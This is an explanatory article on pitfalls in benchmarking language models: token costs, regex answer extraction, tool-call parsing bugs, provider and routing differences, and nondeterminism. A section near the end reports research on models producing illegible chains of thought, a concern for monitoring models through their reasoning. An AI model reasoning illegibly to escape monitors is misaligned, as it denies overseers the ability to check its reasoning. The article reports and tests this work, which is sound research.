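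Prices per token can mislead even more. By Bianconi's figures, Claude Opus 4.7's list price for input is twice GPT-5.4's, but the same tool definitions cost 5.3 times as much. Costs can also rise between versions of a model while the price per token stays the same. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed usage on OpenRouter and found that costs rose 12–27% when customers moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except for short prompts.

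Caching can matter more than the list price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* give the same prices for ordinary input and output, $10 and $50 per million tokens, but reading a million cached tokens costs $1 on the older model and $0.25 on the newer one. Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens from the cache, adds 400,000 to it and writes 100,000:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Either model without caching |
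|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10 million tokens again | $10.00 | $2.50 | $100.00 |
| Adding 400,000 new tokens | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Writing 100,000 tokens | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | $20.00 | $12.50 | $109.00 |

The last column shows how an adapter can distort cost comparisons. Prompt caching works only if the start of the prompt stays exactly the same, so an adapter that inserts the current time at the top of every request can make a model look several times more expensive than it is.

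Cost per solved task avoids most of these problems. It is the total spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved. If one model costs $0.10 per attempt and solves 40% of tasks, each solved task costs $0.25. A model that costs $0.18 per attempt and solves 80% is cheaper, at $0.225 per solved task.

Including failed attempts makes a large difference to the number of tokens used per solved problem when replies run out of tokens. Leins and colleagues count each output token as four input tokens, to reflect typical prices. On this measure, Gemma 4 used about 844,000 tokens per solved chess puzzle with the step-by-step prompt and 467,000 with the plain one. With the step-by-step prompt, 97 replies reached the limit before finishing. Each used 480,000 tokens, and together they account for almost nine-tenths of the tokens the model used with that prompt.

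Evaluators should report the cost per completed task next to accuracy, because a cheap model that solves only the easiest tasks can look efficient on cost alone. Prices change, so they should also publish the date and separate token counts for ordinary input, cached input, reasoning and visible output. Readers can then recalculate the cost at current prices.

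## Reading answers and tool calls out of the response

Once a complete reply arrives, the harness still has to find the answer in it. Many harnesses search the reply with a regular expression, or regex, which is a pattern of characters to match. If nothing matches, the result is a parse failure, and the reply is usually scored zero even if it contains the right answer.

### How a pattern misses an answer

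If parse failures count as wrong, a model's score is

score = P(parsed) × P(correct | parsed)

where P(parsed) is the share of replies in which the harness finds an answer, and P(correct | parsed) is the accuracy of those answers. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their unreadable replies are right as often as the rest. The harness can read every reply from the first model, which scores 80%. It can read only 87.5% of the second model's replies, so that model scores 0.875 × 80%, or 70%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the way the second model writes its answers.

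Small differences in wording or punctuation can cause this. In the table, a harness searches for `Answer: ([A-D])` and takes the first match. The pattern matches the word "Answer", a colon, one space and a capital letter from A to D. The correct answer is always C.

| End of the reply | What the harness reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Answer: C` | C | Right |
| `**Answer:** C` | Nothing | Parse failure |
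| `Answer: **C**` | Nothing | Parse failure |
| `The answer is \boxed{C}` | Nothing | Parse failure |
| `Answer: B looks tempting, but it ignores friction. Answer: C` | B | Wrong |
| `Answer: Carbon dioxide` (the text of option A) | C | Credit for a wrong answer |
| Empty, but the separate reasoning field ends with `Answer: C` | Nothing | Parse failure |

The asterisks are Markdown, a set of symbols that chat programs turn into bold text and other formatting. Models also often put mathematical answers in `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX.

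The server can cause the problem in the last row. If its parser doesn't recognise where the model's thinking ends, it may put the whole reply in the reasoning field and leave the answer field empty. Fixing the parser, or at least flagging these items, is better than searching the reasoning field for every model, because the reasoning may contain answers that the model rejected.

### How often extraction fails

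*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tests. It asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, then searched for that pattern. The table shows the percentage of unreadable replies for some of the models on five tests: MMLU and GPQA (multiple choice), SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), and GSM8K and MATH (mathematics).

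| Model | MMLU | GPQA | SQuAD | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 38.6 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

Larger models generally followed the format more often, but Llama-3 70B followed it far less often on MATH than the 8B version did. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced a readable answer on MMLU but nearly always did on GSM8K. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model's parse-failure rate on one test applies to another.

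Some of these failures are probably truncated replies, since the study capped output at 2,048 tokens. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, 93.3% of Ministral-3 14B's replies were unreadable, compared with 0.4% on ASDiv's easy word problems, so the model could follow the format when its answers were short.

A better measure is the number of points a model loses because correct answers are marked wrong. To estimate this, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compare each reply with the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of its verdicts in a sample of 3,212. The table gives the difference, in points, between the regex score and the score based on these verdicts.

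| Model and type of test | Total difference | From parse failures | From failed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

The last column covers replies in which the harness found an answer but did not recognise it as the correct one. Gemma-3 27B followed the format on the passage questions, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that wordy answers often failed to match the short reference. Qwen-3 32B may have lost points on multiple choice by writing out the option's text after its letter. The score therefore has a third factor:

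score = P(parsed) × P(correct | parsed) × P(accepted | correct and parsed)

This version ignores wrong answers that the harness accepts by mistake. It also shows why a low parse-failure rate doesn't prove that the scoring works. Qwen-3 32B had almost no parse failures on multiple choice, yet regex scoring lowered its rank among the 36 models by an average of nearly 18 places. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on another model, gives an example of the same problem on MMLU, where Gemma-3 27B beat Qwen-3 32B under regex scoring but lost to it when humans judged the answers.

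Most of these models are small or older, but matching also matters for current ones. On Puzzling-Bench, Sharma and colleagues removed Markdown, punctuation and phrases such as "the answer is", converted number words to digits, and then looked for an exact match with the reference. A language model judged the answers that didn't match. Exact matching accepted only 45–60% of the answers finally scored as correct, depending on the model tested. Without the language model judge, the scores would have ranged from 16.9% to 42.8% instead of 28.3% to 74.8%.

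Exact matching can also change the gaps between models' scores, because the share of correct answers it recognises varies from model to model. If two models each solve 60% of the puzzles, and exact matching recognises 45% of one model's correct answers and 60% of the other's, they will score 27% and 36%.

### Scores that changed after rescoring

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found that extraction faults had distorted the mathematics scores on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The test had 1,324 hard problems, and each prompt included five examples of the required format. Models had to end with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference. It rejected answers introduced with different wording, many matrices and sets, and 0.333333 where the reference was 1/3.

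Hugging Face replaced this code with a more tolerant program, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Those for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, which the old code couldn't read. Some models rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face first noticed the fault because Qwen's scores were much lower than those its developers had published, and such a gap is a useful warning sign for any evaluator.

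An earlier case attracted much more attention. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they gave the models 50 easy programming problems, told them to write only code, and sent each reply unchanged to an online judge, which runs programs against test cases. The share of GPT-4's replies that passed fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers took this as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse.

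The June version had started to put its code inside Markdown fences, lines of three backquotes that mark a block of code. These lines aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected programs that would otherwise have passed. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, objected that the researchers had checked whether the code ran as written but not whether it was correct. A revised version of the study includes results with the extra text removed:

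| Model | Passed as written | Passed without the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

When the extra text is removed, GPT-4's 42-point fall becomes an 18-point rise. Some of that rise could be chance because there were only 50 problems, but the table contains no evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

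In another of the study's tests, a formatting problem probably had the opposite effect. GPT-4 had to answer questions through LangChain, a framework for building agents, which required each reply to be in a set format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In Chen and colleagues' example, the March version found the right answer but didn't use the required format, so LangChain returned an error message. From the scores alone, a reader would conclude that GPT-4 had become much worse at programming and much better at research.

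### How a server recognises a tool call

Tool calls depend on more software than written answers, because the server has to translate in both directions. For an open model, the process usually works as follows:

1. The harness sends the tool definitions with the conversation, in JSON.
2. The chat template writes the definitions and messages into the prompt, which ends with a marker that opens the model's turn.
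3. To call a tool, the model writes a marker that opens a tool call, then an ID containing the tool's name, the inputs in JSON and a closing marker.
4. The server's parser finds these markers, extracts the name and inputs, and returns them in a separate field. It also sets the finish reason to "tool_calls".
5. After the harness has run the tool, the template has to write the earlier call and its result into the next prompt.

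If the parser misses a tool call, the harness may receive ordinary text with the finish reason "stop". The harness will then probably treat the text as the agent's final answer and end the task.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents several such faults in detail. An engineer tried to reproduce the tool calling of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM server software. The test was Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which the company released in 2025 after users reported that K2's tool calls worked much better at some providers than at others. It sends 4,000 requests to an endpoint and calculates two metrics.

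**Trigger similarity** measures whether the endpoint calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot AI's own API. Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the endpoint does, and FN the number on which only the official API does. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), recall is TP / (TP + FN), and trigger similarity is their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score:

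F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

**Schema accuracy** is the share of the endpoint's tool calls that have valid inputs, according to the tool's definition:

schema accuracy = valid tool calls / all tool calls

Neither metric checks whether the call was useful. A well-formed search for the wrong thing still passes.

On the official API, K2 made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. On vLLM, it made 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer traced the difference to three faults.

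When vLLM served Moonshot AI's K2, the prompt stopped after the user's message, without the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. The template adds that marker when it receives a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passed only settings that the template code explicitly declared. K2's code accepted this one through a catch-all argument instead, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. An engineer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface that doesn't apply a template, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot AI then changed K2's files to declare the setting.

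**A converted empty message.** When K2 called a tool without writing any text, vLLM converted the message's empty text into a list. K2's template was written for plain text, so it put the list into the prompt as literal characters: `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. This interfered with the model's responses on later turns. Moonshot AI changed the template to accept both forms.

K2's tool calls should have IDs such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the ID at the full stop, so it failed on IDs without one and discarded the whole call, even when the call's inputs were valid. The model was often copying badly formed IDs from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's API corrects those IDs before the model receives them, and the company recommends that other providers do the same.

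The engineer ran the test again after the fixes to K2's files:

| | Moonshot AI's API | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid tool calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The number of valid calls rose more than fourfold while schema accuracy fell, so an evaluator who looked only at schema accuracy would conclude that the fixes had made the server worse. But trigger similarity rose to 83.57% from at most about 32% before the fixes, when K2 made too few calls for it to be higher. According to Moonshot AI, repeated runs of its own API average about 84%, because the model's output varies at random. After the fixes, K2 was therefore about as consistent in when it called a tool on vLLM as on the official API.

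Many of the remaining invalid calls were probably to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot AI's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model write only the names of tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The official API's perfect schema accuracy is therefore due to both the model and the Enforcer, and someone who runs the same weights without the Enforcer will get worse results.

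Like failed requests, invalid calls add up over a long agent task. If 76% of calls are valid, only about a quarter of five-call tasks will have no invalid calls. Many harnesses return an error message and let the agent try again, but retries still use time and tokens.

Moonshot AI has since replaced the verifier with a broader test of providers. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*, prompts for Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, are now built by a program that produces the token sequence directly instead of by a text template. vLLM now constrains K3's tool calls as the model writes them. This should prevent some of the faults that affected K2, but every server that runs K3 has to implement the new method correctly.

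### Remedies and the errors they add

Retrying replies that the parser can't read raises the score partly by giving the model more attempts. Evaluators can instead make the parser more tolerant, have another model read the replies, or force the tested model to use the right format.

**Tolerant parsers** try several patterns in turn. They recover many answers but can also find ones that the model never gave. *ABCD* (2026) reports that when its other patterns fail, the standard scoring code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. A reply that ends "I am not sure" is then scored as option I. *ABCD* instead searches for the full text of an option and, if that fails, picks an answer at random. With ten options, this gives a model credit for, on average, a tenth of its missing answers.

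A careful parser can keep such errors rare. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 replies by hand and found that its parser extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Most of the failures were replies that gave contradictory answers or were very long with no clear answer. The paper excludes the failures from accuracy because it attributes them to the models, but excluding a reply in which a model contradicts itself makes the model look better than it is.

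Tolerant parsers also need testing. Hugging Face's table of example replies that Math-Verify can read includes one with the answer 41, but lists 4 as the extracted answer. This may only be a typo.

**A model as judge** can recognise a correct answer in almost any wording. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether a reply matches the reference answer. They also tested it as a fallback for when the regex found no answer. The table shows how often each method agreed with their reference verdicts.

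| Type of test | Regex | Trained judge | Regex, with the judge for parse failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

The combined method is cheaper but recovers little of the loss, because many errors occur even when the regex finds an answer. Puzzling-Bench avoids this by calling its judge whenever the exact match fails. The trained judge's figures probably make it look somewhat better than it is, because the same model supplied both its training verdicts and the reference verdicts.

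A judge makes two kinds of error. If it rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy A scores

A · (1 − r) + (1 − A) · w

If r and w are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is their true gap multiplied by (1 − r − w). With both error rates at 2%, a ten-point gap shrinks to 9.6 points and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the error rates differ between models, as they do with regexes.

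*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) found that text-matching metrics compress scores in a similar way. It tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, and the contest's jury graded five of the systems. The metrics ranked the systems in the same order as the jury, but scored weak systems about 13 points too high and strong ones too low.

Strong judges seem accurate enough for most comparisons. When Sharma and colleagues scored the same puzzle answers with three recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, no score moved by more than 1.6 points, and no judge favoured its own company's models by as much as one point. Weaker judges were much less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than the main judge, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter. Replacing incomplete reference answers with complete ones lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score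 from 68.9% to 66.1%, because the judge had accepted partial answers.

A model can also extract the answer and leave the comparison to ordinary code. *LogicSkills* (2026) estimates that its extractor was right 98–99% of the time. In the one clear error, the tested model changed its answer partway through the reply and the extractor missed the change. The estimate may overlook other errors, because GPT-4o checked 100 extractions and a human reviewed only the five it flagged and ten others.

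**Constrained output**, or constrained decoding, prevents badly formed replies. At each step, the server gives zero probability to tokens that would break the required format and scales up the others so that they add up to one. If a well-formed reply of T tokens originally had probability p, and Z₁ to Z_T are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, its new probability is

p / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

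No Z can be greater than 1, so every well-formed reply becomes at least as likely as before. If the prompt stays the same and the harness gives no credit for badly formed replies, the constraint can't lower the expected score. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument. In its experiments, constrained output consistently scored higher than unconstrained output when the prompts and required formats matched.

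Asking for the format can still lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form replies with replies in JSON and three other formats. For six open models, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while the constraint itself lowered it by 1.6 points. This second loss is consistent with the formula, because the study also searched badly formed replies for an answer. An unconstrained model could therefore earn credit for a reply that the constraint would have prevented.

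The effect of requiring structured output on scores varies enough to distort comparisons. When models had to use a format without the constraint, three of the four closed models in the study did slightly better on average, while Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points. GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.2 points on MATH with constrained JSON but lost 59.4 with constrained XML. Evaluators who require structured output should therefore test each model with and without it.

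Constraints can also make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid format can take away the space small models may need to work through a problem. The model then returns a wrong answer in a valid format, so the parse-failure rate falls to zero even though the model solves no more problems.

The safest approach is usually to let the model reason freely and put only the final answer in the required format. Lee and colleagues found that separating the two steps recovered most of the lost accuracy. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models on GSM8K and found that average accuracy was 73.6% when models could reason before the final line, and 43.1% when they were instructed to write only that line.

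For multiple choice, an evaluator can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, but this prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. In the same study, average accuracy on MMLU was 39.9% with this method and 62.0% with written answers.

### Whether format should count

One objection to this repair work is that following a format is itself an ability. Chen and colleagues make this point about GPT-4. They considered its failure to write only code a problem, even though the code itself had improved. The objection is stronger in agent tests, because an agent that can't write a valid tool call can't do the work.

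Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that the ability matters but argue that it shouldn't affect measurements of other abilities, such as knowledge or mathematics. *EuroLLM-22B* takes the same view of minor formatting differences such as bold text, and suggests testing format separately with benchmarks designed for it, such as IFEval, which checks whether models follow explicit instructions.

Separate scores are better because readers can use them to answer both questions. In the example at the start of this section, the second model would get 80% for correct answers, 87.5% for following the format and 70% for doing both. A researcher comparing knowledge would use the 80% figure, and a company that needs machine-readable answers would use the 70% figure.

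A format score is fair only if the prompt states the format precisely and the model is responsible for the failure. GPT-4's code fences broke an explicit instruction to write only code, but a bold "Answer:" may not break any instruction. Most of Kimi K2's missing tool calls on vLLM came from prompts that the server had built incorrectly, so counting them against the model would have been a mistake.

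## The same model on different hosts

Kimi K2 made five times as many tool calls on Moonshot AI's servers as on vLLM before the fixes, even though the weights were the same. Each company that hosts an open model decides how to run it, but the model's name in the request usually stays the same.

### What a provider can change

| The provider's choice | How it can change the replies |
|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | Rounded weights slightly change the probability of every token |
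| Inference engine (the program that runs the model) and kernels (its routines for single operations on the chip) | Different engines do the same arithmetic in a different order, and each has its own bugs |
| Batching | The number of requests the server processes together affects how it rounds its results |
| Precision of the cache | The model works from a less exact record of the earlier text |
| Default settings | A request that leaves out the temperature or reasoning effort gets the provider's value |
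| Version of the chat template | An outdated template can put markers or tool definitions in the wrong form |

Quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, saves memory and time. A simple method takes weights between −m and m and rounds each one to the nearest multiple of

s = m / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits. If m is 1, a weight of 0.4000 becomes 0.4016 with 8 bits and 0.4286 with 4. Many providers use fp8, an 8-bit format with finer steps near zero, but fewer bits still mean coarser rounding.

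A precision label is informative only when compared with the precision of the original weights. Many models are released with 16-bit weights, so an fp8 copy has lost some information. DeepSeek released R1's weights in fp8, so a provider can run R1 in fp8 without rounding them further.

The cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token so the server doesn't have to recompute them. Rounding these results saves memory when prompts are long. Any harm from rounding is also likely to be greatest with long prompts, so a benchmark of short questions may miss it.

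Li and colleagues point out that a provider may make changes unrelated to efficiency, such as fine-tuning a model, adding a watermark or safety layer, rewriting prompts, or passing requests to a related variant. They didn't test whether any provider does any of these things.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

The same prompt often produces different replies from one run to the next, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

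Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Thinking Machines found that a server can give different results for the same request because the size of the batch containing it varies. Kernels divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the size of a batch depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which the evaluator can't predict. If a server receives exactly the same batch twice, it produces exactly the same results twice, so the cause isn't the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an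 unpredictable order.

To test the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The rounding differences are tiny, so they change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

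With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 seconds without them, although Thinking Machines had done little to optimise them. A provider that competes on speed has little reason to accept such a slowdown.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change replies significantly, as can the batch size. Reasoning models are affected most, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer.

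There is no obvious reason why rounding of this kind would favour right answers over wrong ones, so evaluators can mostly treat it as noise. But suppose two providers use different chips, and each gives the same reply to a question every time. Their replies to a few questions will differ by chance, and because repeated runs all agree, this will look like a stable difference in quality. Sampling several replies per question at the model's normal temperature is safer, since chance differences then tend to average out.

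### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

In late 2025, Epoch AI ran five open models (gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Kimi K2) on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider, and found differences that rounding can't explain. It averaged four runs for each combination of model and provider. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong.

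Scores differed between providers for every model. The widest spread that The Decoder describes is for GLM-4.6, which Epoch AI tested through 15 providers. Together and Fireworks's own API reached around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud stayed below 40%. Random guessing would give 25%. With 198 questions and four runs, chance would rarely separate two equally good providers by more than about four points. The 40-point gap is therefore too large to be explained by chance, but the ranking among the best providers means little.

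What the gap measures is less clear, because most of the faults that Epoch AI lists are lost replies:

| Fault | Providers named by Epoch AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow | Lost reply |
| Empty or cut-off replies, although the output limit had not been reached | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) | Lost reply |
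| A lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras | Lost reply |
| No reply within ten minutes | None | Lost reply |
| Endless repetition up to the output limit | None | Lost reply, perhaps because of a fault in the model or the server |
| Reasoning effort not passed on | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter) | Possibly worse answers |

Mancer and AtlasCloud both appear in the row for empty or cut-off replies. If GLM-4.6 got 80% of its completed replies right at every provider, a score below 40% would mean that more than half of the replies were lost. Lost replies could explain the whole gap, but so could a mixture of lost replies and worse answers. Epoch AI published its data, so anyone can calculate the accuracy on completed replies alone. That figure could also be misleading, since the lost replies may have been concentrated among the harder questions.

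Epoch AI tested Fireworks both directly and through OpenRouter. Fireworks' own API was among the best for GLM-4.6, but requests through OpenRouter led to rate-limit errors and empty or cut-off replies. If Fireworks ran the same copy of the model for both, the connection or the quota caused these failures. An evaluator who saw only the OpenRouter score might have blamed quantization.

The experiment also understates the effect of low output limits, because Epoch AI dropped providers whose limits were too low for a model, such as those that allowed gpt-oss 120B no more than 32,000 tokens. An evaluator who didn't know about the limits would have included these providers and recorded poor scores.

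Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. Two models are thin evidence for a general rule, but Epoch AI has seen other releases start with bugs that providers later fixed. Li and colleagues found that speed also improved for several models, which returned their first token sooner in the last week observed than in the first. A score from a model's first week may therefore reflect launch problems more than the model's ability.

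Epoch AI normally clears errors before it publishes a model's score, so lost replies shouldn't affect its public results. Worse answers still could, because they arrive with a success code and don't trigger a retry.

### DeepSeek-R1's illegible reasoning

A provider's fault can also produce a misleading research finding. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a paper by Arun Jose at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reported that R1 and some other models often reason in text that people can't follow. That would give researchers who hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning good reason to worry.

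For the R1 experiment, Jose took 100 GPQA-Diamond questions, removed the answer options to make them harder, and collected three replies to each. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.30, and some of the text consisted of unrelated words, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who had often used R1 through OpenRouter and normally found its reasoning fluent even on hard questions, suspected that a badly configured server had made it illegible. Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the providers with legible reasoning were the ones marked as running quantized copies. On that view, R1's reasoning was illegible to begin with, and quantization had distorted it into legible text.

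In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code with a different provider. Jose's settings allowed two providers, Targon in fp8 and Nebius, but the saved records showed that every request went to Targon. By 2026 neither offered R1 on OpenRouter, which left Novita and Azure. A first run used both, but Azure often returned an empty answer, apparently because the model reached its token limit while still reasoning. The final run therefore used only Novita, which also appeared to run R1 in fp8.

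| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Replies scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon figures are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's saved data. The paper gives 29.4% for replies scoring 7 or more, which nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce. The gap is large with either figure, since no Novita reply scored above 5.

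The accuracy figures help identify which provider was at fault, which legibility alone couldn't do. Misconfiguring a model is unlikely to make it better at chemistry, so the provider with better answers is probably serving a version closer to the original. With about 300 replies from each provider, the 3.9-point rise in correct answers could be random, but the 11.5-point fall in incorrect answers is much harder to explain by chance.

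On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been most illegible, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's on the same questions. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the hosts, because the questions were chosen for Targon's poor results on them. If its gibberish appeared partly at random, Targon would also have done better on a second attempt.

Jose found the re-run convincing and wrote that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He said he should have tested the model's abilities at several providers instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still defended other results, including evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. In one analysis of 100 replies to each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. He also thought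 the results for Qwen models depended less on the provider, though he wasn't confident.

The two researchers disagreed less than they first seemed to about whether the gibberish helped. Jose argued that illegible reasoning might be useful to a model even if legible reasoning would be more useful. Nostalgebraist agreed that this was possible and had only meant that the gibberish didn't help compared with legible reasoning. The re-run supports Nostalgebraist's narrower claim. Testing whether illegible reasoning helps at all would mean cutting the reasoning off where it becomes illegible and seeing whether the answers get worse.

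Nobody has identified the fault at Targon. Both providers apparently used fp8, so the nominal precision can't explain the difference. DeepSeek's own API no longer offers R1, so there is no official copy to compare with. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, by another researcher, reports that illegible reasoning was similarly difficult to reproduce in open models, but notes that it does occur in OpenAI's models. The phenomenon may therefore well be real, even though the R1 case undermines the evidence about that model.

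### How a router picks providers

Jose's requests all went to one provider, which at least made the fault consistent. Often a router spreads them over several. In 2025, OpenRouter's documentation described its default rule roughly as follows:

1. The router gives priority to providers without significant recent outages.
2. Among the cheapest of these, it picks one at random, with a probability proportional to 1/price².
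3. If the request fails, it tries the remaining providers.

If three providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, they get about 73%, 18% and 8% of the requests. If the $1 provider has an outage, the $2 provider's share rises to 69%.

Such a rule doesn't select for a faithful copy of the model, and paying more doesn't guarantee one. In mid-2026, the most expensive endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B on OpenRouter ran the model in fp8, while a cheaper one used the original 16-bit precision. Other routers or settings select for speed. On the routing service that Li and colleagues studied, 77.1% of default configurations favoured speed or throughput over cost. They estimate that routing made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster on average than the official API, but they didn't check whether the answers were as good.

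Routing can bias a before-and-after study. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on Monday, changes the prompt, and tests it again on Tuesday. Let a and b be the model's accuracy at two providers, and q₁ and q₂ the first provider's share of the requests on the two days. Even if the new prompt has no effect at all, the expected score changes by

(q₂ − q₁) · (a − b)

These shares can shift a lot between runs. Logs published with nostalgebraist's code include runs of QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with the same configuration. In one run, Nebius handled 90% of the requests and DeepInfra 10%, while in another the split was 15% and 85%. If the model scored 80% at Nebius and 70% at DeepInfra, its overall score would fall from 79% in the first run to 71.5% in the second, with no change to the model or the prompt.

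The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger study has the same expected bias. If the router chose at random with the same probabilities on both days, the shares would converge as the study grew, and the bias would shrink. But outages, prices and traffic change those probabilities from day to day.

Routing can also depend on the experiment. By default, OpenRouter reorders providers for requests that include tools, to improve tool calling. An evaluator who tests the same model with and without tools may therefore also be comparing two sets of providers. Fallbacks could have a similar effect within a single run. If requests that need long replies tend to fail at one provider, the router will send them to the next, which will then answer a disproportionate share of the hard questions.

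Alternating the two prompts throughout the same period would turn much of this bias into noise, though it wouldn't help with the difference in tool routing. Naming a single provider in the request prevents switching between providers, and saving the provider's name with every reply lets readers check which one answered. Nostalgebraist could trace the R1 result to Targon only because Jose's code had saved the names. Even with a single provider, the provider may change its own servers during a study.

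### Faults at a model's own developer

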